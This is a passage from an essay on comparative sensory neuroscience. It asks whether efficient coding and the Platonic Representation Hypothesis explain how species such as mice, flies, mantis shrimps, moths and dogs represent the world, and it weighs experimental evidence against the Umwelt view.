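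Experiments on mice have shown this mixture of effects. In one, researchers raised two groups of mice and added four odorants to one group's water. Intermittent exposure changed the proportions of receptors consistently across animals, while continuous exposure to the same odours had no effect in another group. The model predicts both results, since an odour that never varies provides no new information.

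The match is only qualitative. The mouse experiment covered 1,115 receptor types, but Teşileanu and colleagues had response data for only 59. Nobody had recorded the odours in the cages, so they used randomly generated ones. They also compared mammal species and found that those with more neurons in the nose, estimated from its area, tend to have more working receptor genes, as the model predicts. That comparison is suggestive at best, because the prediction assumes that the odours and the available receptors stay the same.

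Not every sensory system adjusts to its current surroundings. *Undoing of firing rate adaptation enables invariant population codes* reports that flies do not adapt their representation of an odour to the background and have mechanisms that keep it stable. A stable code may waste some capacity, but it would let a fly recognise the same odour in different places.

### When different animals get the same code

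The same principle can also explain features that species share. The standard example is the edge detector, a cell that responds to a boundary between light and dark at a particular angle. In 1996 Olshausen and Field derived such detectors from sparse coding, which represents each image with as few active units as possible. Their method describes a small patch of a photograph, $x$, as a weighted sum of basic patterns $\phi_i$, and looks for the patterns and weights $a_i$ that minimise

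$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_i a_i \phi_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i)$$

The first part is the error in rebuilding the patch. The second is a penalty for activity, which $S$ defines and $\lambda$ scales. Nothing in the formula refers to edges, but the patterns become small bars and edges at various angles when the patches come from natural scenes. These patterns resemble the preferred stimuli of many cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes.

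Bosch and colleagues accept that edge detectors break down natural images efficiently when energy is limited. This fits the Umwelt explanation that animals share edge detectors because edges are common in almost any scene. Atick reports that natural scenes are also alike in their brightness variations, which get weaker at finer detail in almost the same way everywhere.

The olfactory systems of mice and flies are a comparable case. Both have broadly responsive receptors, use one receptor type per neuron, and send signals from all the neurons of a type to the same small relay stations. *Convergent motifs of early olfactory processing are recapitulated by layer-wise efficient coding* (Fernández del Castillo, Pashakhanloo and colleagues, 2025) derives this layout by maximising information one stage at a time. Insects and mammals evolved their large receptor families independently, so shared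 ancestry is a poor explanation for the match. But mice and flies have different receptors, so they could still arrange the same odours quite differently.

### Whether this counts as a universal account

Efficient coding works like a function that takes the signals in an animal's surroundings, the noise and capacity of its nerves, and the quantity it has to represent, and returns a code. The principle is universal if the same function applies to every animal, but the representation is universal only if the function also returns the same code for all of them. That requires their inputs to be alike, or to differ only in ways that don't change the code.

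A universalist can reasonably say that a general theory should explain different codes with one function. Harper and colleagues take this view. Jeffress's model and the two-population model had seemed to be competing explanations, but under efficient coding both are special cases of a single rule. Physical laws are also considered universal, even though they give predictions only once masses and distances are specified.

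Bosch and colleagues can reply that this gives up the claim they oppose. They argue that universality relies on normative theories, which explain a code as the best solution to a problem, and assumes that all systems face the same problem, representing objective reality. Efficient coding does not support that assumption. It can predict a code only given the statistics of the habitat and the size of the head, so it is already a theory of ecological constraints. This reply seems right about representations and is compatible with the universalist's point about principles. The success of efficient coding supports shared representations only where the inputs are shared, as they largely are for edges.

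Applying the principle also requires a judgement about what is useful. The bits in these equations measure how unexpected a signal is, which Atick notes is separate from what it means. He accepts that an animal with very specific needs might do better with a detector for one kind of prey than with an efficient description of the whole scene. Rate-distortion theory also leaves open what counts as useful.

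The most serious charge against the approach is that this freedom lets researchers choose the constraints afterwards to fit the data. Cats and guinea pigs have nearly the same largest delay, but their codes change at different frequencies, higher than the model predicts in cats and lower in guinea pigs. Harper and colleagues suggest that cats, as predators, concentrate on sounds from straight ahead and so have a smaller effective range of delays. For guinea pigs, they suggest that natural surroundings may produce longer delays than those measured. Each explanation is plausible, but together they could account for a mismatch in either direction.

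A similar problem affects explanations of why people stop noticing delays between the ears in high-pitched pure tones. One proposal is that the loss protects listeners from ambiguous delays. Hartmann and Macaulay (2014), in *Anatomical limits on interaural time differences*, calculated that this works only if the human brainstem evolved or developed for heads 50 per cent smaller than those of adults today. Smaller ancestors or infancy could explain the mismatch, but appealing to them without independent evidence would be ad hoc. The loss may not be an adaptation. *Behavioural sensitivity to binaural spatial cues in ferrets* attributes the corresponding limit in ferrets mainly to the auditory nerve, whose timing becomes less precise between 1,000 and 3,000 hertz.

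The charge is weaker when researchers measure the constraints separately, as Laughlin did with contrasts. Kostal, Lansky and Rospars (2008) reversed the argument in *Efficient Olfactory Coding in the Pheromone Receptor Neuron of a Moth*. They started from the properties of a neuron that male moths use to detect the scent of females, and calculated which properties the drifting scent would need for that neuron to be as efficient as possible, including how often it would vanish and how its concentration would vary. Field measurements agreed well with the calculation.

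Experiments on mice could provide a stricter test. Teşileanu and colleagues have published a program that predicts the number of neurons of each type from the receptors' responses and the statistics of the odours. If researchers measured both, ran the program and only then counted the neurons, they could not adjust the constraints to fit the counts.

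## Species that sense different parts of the world

An animal's receptors limit what it can represent. Receptors also evolve, although researchers who study efficient coding usually take them as given and work out how best to use their signals. Much of Bosch and colleagues' evidence against universality comes from unusual senses. Besides the bee's ultraviolet vision, they cite the many photoreceptors of the mantis shrimp, a moth that steers by the stars, the echolocation of bats and dolphins, and migratory birds' ability to detect the Earth's magnetic field.

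Few people would call these differences noise, but they may not all be adaptive. Bosch and colleagues cite a comparison in which patterns of coordinated brain activity reflected how closely species are related. This makes the differences systematic, but inheritance alone would produce the same pattern.

### How receptors set the dimensions of colour

A photoreceptor's response depends on how much light it catches. Wang and Marshall (2025), in *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system*, calculate this from three quantities at each wavelength $\lambda$:

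$$q_i = \int S_i(\lambda)\,R(\lambda)\,I(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

Here $S_i$ is the sensitivity of receptor $i$, $R$ is the share of light that a surface reflects, and $I$ is the illumination. The result is a single number, so a receptor can respond equally to a dim light at a wavelength it absorbs well and a bright light at a wavelength it absorbs poorly. An animal with one type of receptor therefore sees brightness but not colour. With two types, it can compare their responses, and the ratio between them stays the same when the light gets brighter. In general, $n$ types of receptor give $n$ numbers, and overall brightness takes up one dimension, leaving at most $n-1$ for colour.

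Most mammals have two types of colour receptor, most people have three, and birds have four. Honeybees also have three, but their range includes ultraviolet and excludes red. In a hypothetical example, five surfaces reflect the following shares of the light in four bands:

| Surface | Ultraviolet | Blue | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tip of a petal | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Base of the petal | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
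| Ripe fruit | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Unripe fruit | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Dark bark | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Suppose that a person has one receptor each for blue, green and red, and a bee has one each for ultraviolet, blue and green. Another mammal has a receptor for blue and one that averages green and red. The bee can see an ultraviolet pattern on a petal that the person and the other mammal cannot, but it confuses ripe fruit with bark. The other mammal confuses ripe fruit with unripe fruit because its second receptor has the same response, 0.3, to both.

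Anyone who knew how a person's three types of colour receptor responded to a light could calculate the responses of a mammal with two types, so that mammal's colour vision is a coarser version of the person's. But a bee's responses can't be calculated from a person's, or a person's from a bee's, because each has a receptor for light that the other cannot detect.

Ultraviolet vision helps bees find flowers, many of which have ultraviolet patterns, but it may not have evolved for that purpose. Many insects that do not visit flowers also see ultraviolet, so the flowers may have evolved to suit the bees' eyes.

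### Twelve receptor types and coarse colours

Mantis shrimps are predatory crustaceans that live on coral reefs. Some have 12 types of colour receptor, which could in principle give them 11 dimensions of colour. *A different form of color vision in Mantis Shrimp* (Thoen, How and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the extra receptors help them tell colours apart.

They trained between four and seven animals of a small species, *Haptosquilla trispinosa*, to recognise ten colours. According to Popular Science's *Mantis Shrimp Vision Is Not As Mindblowing As You’ve Been Told*, an animal then had to choose between a colour it knew and one that differed by 5 to 100 nanometres in wavelength. Each colour appeared at the end of an optic fibre, and the animal earned food by attacking the right one. The researchers changed the other colour until the animal could no longer tell the two apart. Wang and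 Marshall compare the result with the limits for other species:

| Animal | Types of colour receptor | Smallest difference it can detect (nanometres) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3 | 1–8 |
| Goldfish | 4 | 3–20 |
| Honeybee | 3 | 5–20 |
| Mantis shrimp | 12 | 15–25 |

The limits are given as ranges because every animal discriminates some wavelengths better than others. Honeybees and goldfish discriminate about as poorly as the mantis shrimp at their worst wavelengths, but the mantis shrimp doesn't come close to their best performance at any wavelength.

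This is possible because fine discrimination depends on comparing receptors as well as having them. Suppose that two receptors have bell-shaped sensitivity curves of equal height and width $\sigma$, with peaks at wavelengths $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. For light of a single wavelength,

$$\ln\frac{q_2}{q_1} = \frac{\mu_2-\mu_1}{\sigma^2}\left(\lambda - \frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2}\right)$$

If the peaks are at 500 and 560 nanometres and $\sigma$ is 40, the ratio changes by almost 4 per cent for each nanometre. With only two types of receptor, an animal that can detect a 5 per cent change in the ratio could distinguish lights whose wavelengths differ by about 1.3 nanometres.

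An animal with 12 receptor types could be much worse at telling colours apart if it did not compare their responses. If the receptors divided the range from 300 to 720 nanometres into equal bands, each band would be 35 nanometres wide. An animal that went only by which receptor responded most could not distinguish two lights in the same band. Two lights 15 nanometres apart would fall in the same band 57 per cent of the time, and two lights 25 nanometres apart 29 per cent of the time. Real mantis shrimps start to notice a difference at roughly 15 to 25 nanometres.

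Even an animal that compared the signals from all its receptors would gain little from having 12 types. Streets, England and Marshall (2022) report in *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans* that about four types are enough to capture almost all the colour information on Earth. Most natural surfaces reflect similar amounts of light at neighbouring wavelengths, so extra receptors mostly duplicate information from the others.

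Thoen's team therefore proposed that mantis shrimps recognise colours without comparing receptors. Instead, the brain would identify the whole pattern of 12 responses, much as a scanner identifies a barcode. The animal would need many receptors because each one covers only a small part of the spectrum. Justin Marshall, who led the study, suggested that this would be faster because it skips the neurons that make comparisons in other animals. Speed would suit a hunter that ambushes its prey, but Yong (2014), in *The Mantis Shrimp Sees Like A Satellite*, describes the idea as conjecture.

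Later experiments suggest that mantis shrimps make some comparisons after all. If they only recognised patterns, they should confuse pale colours with grey, because both activate the receptors similarly. Streets and colleagues found that *H. trispinosa* could distinguish red, orange, green and blue from grey, and that it did better with pale red and pale blue than with the stronger versions.

Wang and Marshall then tested the animals under coloured light. Under green light, a grey object mostly reflects green, so it activates much the same receptors as a green object. The animals still chose a green target over two grey ones 76 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for guessing. They chose red targets under red light 74 per cent of the time, but blue targets under blue light only 40 per cent of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing. The blue and grey targets may have offered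 too little contrast. The samples were also small. Only 20 of the 69 animals in training performed reliably enough to include, and only four of those had learned blue.

Wang and Marshall conclude that mantis shrimps combine both methods. Four rows of the eye each contain receptors for neighbouring parts of the spectrum. The animal may compare receptors within a row while also recognising the overall pattern. This could explain why mantis shrimps in the 2014 experiment discriminated colours best at four places in the spectrum, which roughly match the four rows.

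None of this shows that the mantis shrimp's unusual eye is adaptive. Researchers have suggested benefits besides speed, such as keeping colours stable as underwater light changes or reducing the effect of flicker in shallow water. They would need to show that a mantis shrimp with a simpler eye does worse at one of these tasks. Living mantis shrimp species also belong to one lineage, which separated from other crustaceans about 400 million years ago, so their shared eye design counts as only one piece of evidence.

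A universalist can also cite Zaidi, Marshall and colleagues (2014), who report in *Evolution of neural computations* a similarity in how mantis shrimp and primate brains decode colour, although mantis shrimps do it near the start of visual processing and primates do it much later. Very different receptors may therefore lead to partly similar computations.

### A fly that specialises in a toxic fruit

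Fruit flies offer better evidence of adaptation because researchers can alter a single gene and measure the effect on the fly's behaviour. *Drosophila sechellia* lives only in the Seychelles and specialises in noni, a toxic fruit that it eats and lays its eggs on. Two close relatives, *D. simulans* and the common laboratory fly *D. melanogaster*, live on many foods and show little attraction to noni. According to *Evolution of olfactory circuits in insects*, *D. sechellia* separated from *D. simulans* only about 250,000 years ago and from *D. melanogaster* about three million years ago.

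Auer, Khallaf and colleagues, in *Olfactory receptor and circuit evolution promote host specialisation*, found that some sensory channels respond differently in *D. sechellia* than in *D. melanogaster*, but found no channel for noni that *D. melanogaster* lacked. The *D. sechellia* version of one receptor, Or22a, is much more sensitive to methyl esters, a group of noni odours. *D. sechellia* also has about three times as many neurons carrying this receptor, and the part of the brain that receives their signals is nearly twice as large. The next neurons in the pathway branch into an area that the corresponding neurons in the other two species do not reach.

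The researchers tested whether the receptor matters by releasing flies in a wind tunnel with a source of noni odour. *D. sechellia* flies without Or22a were much less attracted to the odour. Removing a different receptor, Or35a, had no such effect, so the loss was not simply due to altering the flies' genes. Restoring *D. sechellia*'s own version of Or22a brought attraction almost back to normal, but the *D. melanogaster* version did not. *D. melanogaster* flies were also more attracted to noni with the *D. sechellia* receptor than with their own. Changing just three amino acids in the *D. melanogaster* version gave it the same effect.

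When the researchers changed the fly's sensory code, it became worse at finding its food. We lack this kind of evidence for the mantis shrimp. The researchers did not measure how many offspring the flies left in the wild, but a specialist that cannot find its host will probably leave few.

Changes to Or22a alone cannot explain why *D. sechellia* and *D. simulans* behave differently, because the *D. simulans* version of the receptor worked as well as *D. sechellia*'s own. Other receptors also contribute. *Odor-regulated oviposition behavior in an ecological specialist* reports that Ir75b responds to hexanoic acid in *D. sechellia* but mainly to butyric acid in its two relatives, and that *D. sechellia* needs this receptor to lay eggs in response to hexanoic acid.

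Neuron numbers matter too. In the efficient coding model of the nose, extra neurons are useful because averaging their responses reduces noise. *Olfactory sensory neuron population expansions influence projection neuron adaptation* tested the effect of neuron numbers in *D. sechellia* by activating or silencing known proportions of the neurons. Having more of them made flies track noni odour more strongly and for longer. The next neurons in the pathway adapted less, probably because neighbouring pathways inhibited them less, but they did not become more sensitive or more reliable. The extra neurons may therefore help a fly follow the smell of noni once it has found it, without helping it detect a faint smell.

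Other specialists have similar expansions. In *Host plant-driven sensory specialization in Drosophila erecta*, Linz, Baschwitz and colleagues (2013) found that *D. erecta* has extra neurons for a characteristic odour of screw pine, its preferred fruit. *Odorant Receptors Mediating Avoidance of Toxic Mustard Oils in Drosophila melanogaster* reports a comparable increase in flies that live on mustard plants. These specialists have different hosts, so the repeated pattern supports an adaptive explanation. The benefit may differ between species, though. Linz and colleagues attribute *D. erecta*'s greater sensitivity to its extra neurons, while the later study found no such gain in *D. sechellia*.

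Another noni-adapted fly, *D. yakuba mayottensis*, lacks both the receptor changes and the extra neurons, so it must find the same fruit in another way. This counts against the idea that each task has a single best representation. It is also a problem for the Umwelt hypothesis, which predicts that systems align when their constraints overlap. Supporters would have to attribute the mismatch to the flies' different ancestry or to some difference in how they live.

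### A moth's star compass

The Bogong moth can navigate by the stars without an exotic sense, because it sees much the same stars as people do. Each spring, billions of these moths fly up to 1,000 kilometres across south-eastern Australia to cool mountain caves they have never visited. The same moths fly back in autumn to breed.

In *Bogong moths use a stellar compass for long-distance navigation at night*, Dreyer, Adden and colleagues (2025) tethered migrating moths in a flight simulator that let them turn freely. They projected a moonless night sky above each moth and used electric coils to cancel the Earth's magnetic field, which the moths can also sense. The table gives the average flight direction, where 0° is north and 180° is south.

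| Projected sky | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 168° (70 moths) | 341° (54 moths) |
| Rotated by 180° | 355° (68 moths) | 167° (56 moths) |
| Stars in random positions | No common direction (58 moths) | No common direction (49 moths) |

Under the natural sky, the moths flew roughly south in spring and north in autumn, as they do when migrating. Rotating the sky 180 degrees reversed their direction. They were disoriented under an equally bright sky with randomly placed stars, so they must have used the arrangement of the stars. In an outdoor test in autumn, 44 moths still flew roughly north under heavy cloud, presumably by using the magnetic field.

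The researchers also recorded from 28 neurons in the moths' brains while rotating the projected sky. Each neuron responded most strongly at a particular orientation, but lost this preference when the stars were in random positions. The 18 neurons with a single preferred direction tended to respond most strongly when the moth would have been facing south, in both spring and autumn, although the moths fly in opposite directions in the two seasons. The neurons therefore seem to represent the direction the moth is facing, not where it wants to go. The researchers do not yet know which features of the sky the moth relies on. In a small test, five of six neurons responded to both a bright dot and a bar that imitated parts of the Milky Way.

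The star compass serves the moth's migration, but it does not conflict with universality in the way that ultraviolet vision might. The direction of south is a fact about the world, and birds that migrate at night also work it out from the stars. A universalist could say that two very different animals have discovered the same structure. On the Umwelt view, they share a compass because they share a task. The way other animals use the stars favours the second explanation. Dung beetles, for example, use them to keep to a straight line but are not known to use them to head for a particular place.

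### Similar eyes from separate origins

The best evidence for universality in sensory biology comes from convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes with a lens that focuses an image on a sheet of receptors, although their last common ancestor had no such eye. Bosch and colleagues accept that photoreceptor systems evolved several times independently. If evolution keeps producing the same design, that design may be close to the best way to sense light, and there may also be a best way to represent what is seen.

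On the Umwelt view, similar eyes result from shared constraints. The same laws of optics apply to every animal, and a large animal that needs a sharp image has few ways to form one. Insects are smaller and mostly have compound eyes, made of many tiny lenses. Repeated evolution of a design shows that it works well for animals with a common problem, but both views predict this.

Species with similar eyes can still represent the world differently. Octopus eyes form images in much the same way as human eyes, but most octopuses have only one type of photoreceptor, so they cannot see colour by comparing receptor types, as people do.

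Representations can also overlap between species whose sense organs have little in common. Bosch and colleagues point out that sight, echolocation, touch and whiskers can all reveal a solid object in an animal's path. Almost any animal that moves has to avoid collisions, so it needs some representation of obstacles.

### How much the difference in sensors explains

Huh and colleagues can accept most of this evidence, because the capped version of their hypothesis only predicts agreement about what two systems can both observe. People have no receptors for a petal's ultraviolet pattern or the direction of a magnetic field, so the hypothesis does not predict that they will represent these things as bees and birds do. A universalist could add that people have learned about both by building instruments, which suggests that sufficiently capable systems are not limited to the sensors they start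 with. However, reading a compass does not give a scientist a bird's sense of direction.

This reply works fully for ultraviolet vision and magnetic sensing, but only partly for echolocation, which provides some of the same information as vision. It requires giving up the strong form of universality for animals as they are, because their sensors differ. It also requires accepting one of the constraints that Bosch and colleagues list. Receptors themselves evolve, so an animal's way of life can affect what it represents by affecting what it can observe.

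The reply does less to explain the mantis shrimp, whose receptors cover the whole human range of colours and could support much finer discrimination than its behaviour shows. The information seems to be lost after it reaches the eye. A universalist could attribute this to the animal's small brain, since the capped hypothesis also allows for limited capacity. That explanation is less convincing for *D. sechellia* and *D. simulans*, close relatives with similar brains. Their Or22a receptors are interchangeable in the wind tunnel, and the species differ partly in neuron numbers and wiring. But they also differ in other receptors, so comparing them does not isolate the effects of neuron numbers and wiring.

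Unless researchers decide beforehand what two animals can both observe, a universalist could attribute almost any mismatch to their sensors. A fairer test would use stimuli that vary only in ways both animals can detect. For a person and a bee, these could be surfaces that differ in how much blue and green light they reflect but not in how much ultraviolet or red. The capped hypothesis predicts that both would represent the similarities between these surfaces in much the same way, except for detail that the bee's smaller brain loses. If bees represented the colours of local flowers as especially far apart, and this effect grew as they became better at telling colours apart, neither their sensors nor their limited capacity would explain it.

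## Species that receive similar signals and organise them differently

Pet dogs live in the same homes as people and see many of the same things. They have two types of colour receptor instead of three, and they lack a fovea, the small patch of the retina that gives people sharp central vision. But some differences between pictures are large enough for both species to see easily. If dogs and people organise those pictures differently, differences between their eyes cannot fully explain it, and the capped version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is harder to defend.

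### Faces and backs of heads

Bunford, Hernández-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Brain Imaging Reveals Analogous and Divergent Patterns*, scanned 20 awake dogs and 30 people as they watched the same two-second videos of dog faces, human faces and the backs of dog and human heads. The back of a head is a strict comparison for a face because it is also part of a living animal and has about the same size and outline.

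In people, several brain regions responded more to faces than to backs of heads. No region did so in dogs, even at a more lenient statistical threshold, but an area on both sides of the dog brain responded more to dogs than to people, whichever way the heads were facing. The preference for the viewer's own species was larger than the preference for faces in 94.6 per cent of the cortex that responded to the videos in dogs, and in 10.8 per cent in people. These figures do not measure how much larger it was.

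The researchers then used RSA to compare the two species' brains in two ways. They first matched each video with itself, so dog faces in a dog's brain corresponded to dog faces in a person's, and found no dog region that arranged the videos as the selected human regions did. They next matched videos by whether they showed the viewer's own species, so dog faces in a dog's brain corresponded to human faces in a person's. With this matching, several dog regions arranged the videos similarly to the human amygdala, which helps process emotional cues, or the fusiform gyrus, which helps process faces. Dogs and people may therefore both distinguish their own species from another, which would put the same video in a different place in each species' representation.

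Bunford and colleagues attribute this resemblance mainly to how both species separate the faces of their own kind from other faces. That separation cannot explain why the second comparison worked better than the first, because the distance between dog faces and human faces, one of six distances among the four kinds of video, is the same under either matching. The improvement must come from something else, such as the distance between each species' faces and the backs of its heads, or the consistency of responses to each kind of video.

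An earlier study, *Awake fMRI reveals a specialized region in dog temporal cortex* (Dilks, Cook and colleagues, 2015), seems to contradict the main result. It scanned six dogs and found a region that responded more to human and dog faces than to everyday objects. But a region that responds to any part of an animal would also show this difference. *Functionally analogous body- and animacy-responsive areas are present in the dog* supports that explanation. It compared faces with bodies and objects, and found areas sensitive to living things in both dogs and people, but face-specific areas only in people.

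Dogs could still have a face area that these scans were too coarse to detect. Bunford and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the same scans clearly showed the dogs' preference for their own species. They suggest that dogs rely less than people do on faces, and more on the whole body, to judge what another animal wants or is attending to. This would make the difference adaptive, but nobody has tested whether a dog with a more human-like response to faces would do worse.

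Differences in eyesight may also contribute. Bunford and colleagues note that fine distinctions between visual categories may develop less in animals with poor acuity. They describe an earlier experiment in which only 20 per cent of dogs could learn to tell their owner's face from a stranger's when the outline of the head was hidden. Dogs probably do not need sharp vision to tell a face from the back of a head, but they may have less reason to specialise in faces if they cannot see the details that distinguish one face from another.

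### Objects and actions in films

In *Through a Dog's Eyes* (2022), Phillips, Gillette and colleagues filmed everyday scenes from about knee height, including people hugging, dogs playing and cars driving past. Two dogs and two people each watched 90 minutes of the silent footage in a scanner. The researchers trained a program on each viewer's brain activity to identify either what was on screen (a dog, a person or a car) or what was happening (talking, eating or sniffing), and tested it on scenes not used in training.

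To see how much of the program's success was due to chance, the researchers shuffled the labels 1,000 times and ranked the real result against the shuffled ones. A program that had learned nothing would rank near the 50th percentile.

| Viewer | Accuracy, objects | Percentile, objects | Accuracy, actions | Percentile, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 69% | above 99 | 72% | above 99 |
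| Second person | 68% | above 99 | 69% | above 99 |
| Bhubo (dog) | 61% | 57 | 63% | 87 |
| Daisy (dog) | 61% | 43 | 62% | 60 |

Phillips and colleagues conclude that the program could identify both objects and actions from human brain activity, but only actions from dog brain activity. They suggest that the dogs paid more attention to what was happening than to who was doing it. Dogs also have no hands, so objects may matter to them differently than they do to us.

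The evidence for this is weak. The dogs' accuracy was almost the same for objects and actions, and Daisy's result for actions was only slightly better than chance. It rose to the 76th percentile when the researchers added petting and playing to the list of actions. The researchers calculated their very small p-value for actions from 100 ways of dividing the same recordings, which are not 100 independent tests. With only two dogs, the difference could also reflect variation between individuals.

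*Action observation reveals a network with divergent temporal and parietal cortex engagement* reports that watching actions activated visual areas and areas for bodily sensation in both dogs and people, but that the two species used other parts of the cortex differently.

The films may also have meant less to the dogs because they had no sound or smell, and a screen may make everything look like a toy. Gillette, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Using Live and Video Stimuli to Localize Face and Object Processing Regions*, note that most dogs do not naturally engage with flat images. They compared videos with live actors and real objects. Videos were enough to locate the relevant regions, but the face regions in people and the corresponding region in dogs seemed to respond more strongly to live stimuli. A dog's weak response to a filmed face may therefore understate its response to a real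 one, though the same is true of people.

Training is harder to rule out. Dogs need long practice to lie still in a scanner, while people need only a short instruction. The two dogs in the film study had already taken part in eight and eleven other studies. But these dogs had, if anything, seen more human faces than most, which should have made a face preference easier to find.

### Network models of mouse visual cortex

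Researchers can compare mouse neurons with many artificial networks to see which features of a network improve the match. Networks that predicted activity in monkey visual cortex well had predicted mouse neurons poorly. In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023) asked whether this was because the networks' resolution, training objective or depth was wrong for a mouse.

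Researchers used recordings from 1,731 neurons in six visual areas of mice that viewed 118 natural scenes 50 times each. For each artificial network, they fitted a linear map from its units to the neurons on half the scenes and tested the predictions on the other half. They also measured how well one mouse's neurons predicted another's, which sets a realistic target for a network.

VGG16, the network that earlier mouse studies had borrowed from work on primates, reached 56 per cent of this target. The best network reached 90 per cent. The table gives the scores before this adjustment but after correction for noise in the recordings. Networks in the "labels" rows learned to name the objects in photographs. Those in the "contrastive" rows learned without labels to give altered versions of one photograph similar representations and to keep the representations of different photographs apart.

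| Network | Training | Image width (pixels) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Labels | 224 | 26.0 |
| VGG16 | Labels | 64 | 33.2 |
| VGG16 | Contrastive | 64 | 37.8 |
| AlexNet (8 layers) | Labels | 64 | 37.3 |
| AlexNet (8 layers) | Contrastive | 64 | 41.3 |
| ResNet-101 (about 100 layers) | Contrastive | 64 | 39.9 |
| Small 4-layer network | None | 64 | 32.8 |

Starting from the original VGG16, blurrier images add about 7 points, contrastive training adds 4 to 5, and switching to AlexNet adds 3 to 4. The best image width fits what is known about mouse eyes, which resolve about one pixel per degree across a field of roughly 60 to 90 degrees. Much coarser images made the predictions worse.

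The largest gain therefore comes from imitating the mouse's sensors, which fits the capped version of universality. The evidence on depth is weaker. Very deep networks did slightly worse than AlexNet on these recordings, but on a second set, made with a different method, AlexNet and ResNet-101 tied at 31.6 per cent. A shallow network thus predicts mouse neurons at least as well as a very deep one, whereas in macaques networks with at least 50 layers predict neurons better than those with fewer than 18.

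Copying the mouse's anatomy in more detail did not help. Shi, Tripp and colleagues (2022) built *MouseNet*, a network based on measurements of the connections between mouse brain areas and estimates of the number of neurons in each. In tests by Nayebi and colleagues, it scored 31.1 per cent when trained with labels and 36.0 per cent with contrastive training. The first score is lower than the roughly 33 per cent that the small network reached without training. An untrained network can score this well because the fitted map can find useful combinations among many arbitrary features, so only improvement over that score is evidence that a network learned something mouse-like.

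In primates, contrastive networks and networks trained with labels predict neural responses about equally well, but in mice the contrastive networks do better. Nayebi and colleagues argue that mice need a general-purpose visual system. They tested this by training a simulated rodent with a fixed visual network to collect rewards in a maze. Its average reward was 297 with the contrastive network and 262 with the network trained on labels, although both networks had learned from the same photographs.

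When the researchers trained visual networks in the maze, the one that learned directly from rewards earned more than the contrastive one (462 compared with 412). But the contrastive network transferred better to other visual tasks, such as judging an object's position or size, and matched mouse neurons better. This is some evidence that the mouse's visual cortex serves many tasks rather than one. The result also fits the formal argument by Huh and colleagues that a contrastive learner recovers the statistics of the world without any particular goal.

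In primates, networks that are better at naming objects also tend to predict neurons better, but Nayebi and colleagues found no such relation in mice. A simple classifier attached to the best mouse model named only 16 per cent of test photographs correctly, while a 152-layer network named 65 per cent but predicted mouse neurons less well. These results do not support the idea that the mouse has a rougher version of the primate's representation. If it did, we would expect networks that are better at naming objects to predict its neurons at least somewhat better.

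Networks trained on ordinary photographs, mostly of things that matter to people, matched mouse neurons better than networks trained on simulated views from a rodent's height in a maze. This seems to count against the Umwelt hypothesis. Nayebi and colleagues suspect that the simulated images were not realistic enough, which is plausible because a maze with a few coloured walls has much less variety than a million photographs. Until someone trains a network on what wild mice see, the comparison cannot show how much a mouse's surroundings shape its visual cortex.

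### Agreement between monkeys, people and mice

The classic evidence of agreement between species comes from a 2008 study in which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared how monkeys and people responded to images of a wide range of living and non-living things. *Representational maps in the brain* describes the experiment as influential. The team recorded from single neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, scanned the same region in people, and compared the two species by RSA. Both species separated living from non-living things, and their arrangements of the images were alike.

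This agreement is more convincing because the recording methods differed. Electrodes record individual neurons, while each point in a scan averages over a great many, so this difference would be more likely to hide a match than to create one. The distinction between living and non-living things may also extend beyond primates, since dogs have brain areas that respond more to animals than to objects.

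However, two species can have a high RSA score because they separate the same two broad categories, even if they represent the items within each category differently. Suppose that both species see pictures of ten animals and ten objects. The pictures form 190 pairs, 90 within a category and 100 across categories. If both species represent every cross-category pair as further apart than every within-category pair, but the order is otherwise random, the expected rank correlation is still about 0.75. Researchers can check for finer agreement by calculating the correlation separately within each category.

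In *Auditory perceptual maps in humans and mice share common structures*, Seiler, Cazzetta and colleagues compared how humans and mice hear one-second sounds made of 3 to 11 short bursts of noise. The 152 human participants rated how similar each pair of sounds was, then learned to sort the sounds into two groups, for money, under three different rules. Eleven mice learned to poke their noses into a port for water when they heard 8 or more bursts, and to hold back when they heard 6 or fewer, to avoid a puff of air.

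The researchers estimated the similarity of two sounds from how often the animals responded to each:

$$s_{ij} = 1 - |p_i - p_j|$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of a response to sound $i$. Two sounds that the mice treated alike get a score near 1. Across the 171 pairs of the 19 sounds that both species heard, similarities in mice correlated at 0.88 with similarities in people who had learned the same rule, and at 0.77 with the people's ratings before training.

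The first correlation is less impressive than it looks, because both species had learned to respond to the number of bursts, and any two animals that learn the same rule will treat the sounds in similar ways. The formula also gives each sound a single number, so it can only arrange the sounds along a line. A mouse might hear differences in rhythm that people ignore, but those differences would not show up unless they changed how often the mouse poked.

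The comparison with people's untrained ratings avoids part of this problem, because nobody had told the raters to attend to the number of bursts, yet it influenced their ratings far more than rhythm did. But the mice had still learned that rule, and in people the correlation between the ratings and later behaviour depended heavily on which rule they learned. It was 0.90 when the rule was about the number of bursts, 0.52 for how irregular the rhythm was, and 0.22 for whether more bursts came in the first or second half. Some of that drop occurred because people found the last two rules hard to learn. Seiler and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the mice on only one feature and that the sounds' own structure may explain part of the match. Untrained mice, or mice trained on rhythm, would provide a stronger test.

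Mice and people have very different hearing ranges, but the researchers chose sounds that differed mainly in timing, which both species can follow. Two species can behave very similarly when they can hear the same differences and those differences matter to them. Universality and the Umwelt hypothesis both predict this.

### Evolutionary distance and adaptation

Bosch and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Xu and colleagues as evidence of adaptation. The study compared species by their functional connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. More closely related species had more similar patterns, so Bosch and colleagues infer that evolutionary distance predicts how similar two species' representations are.

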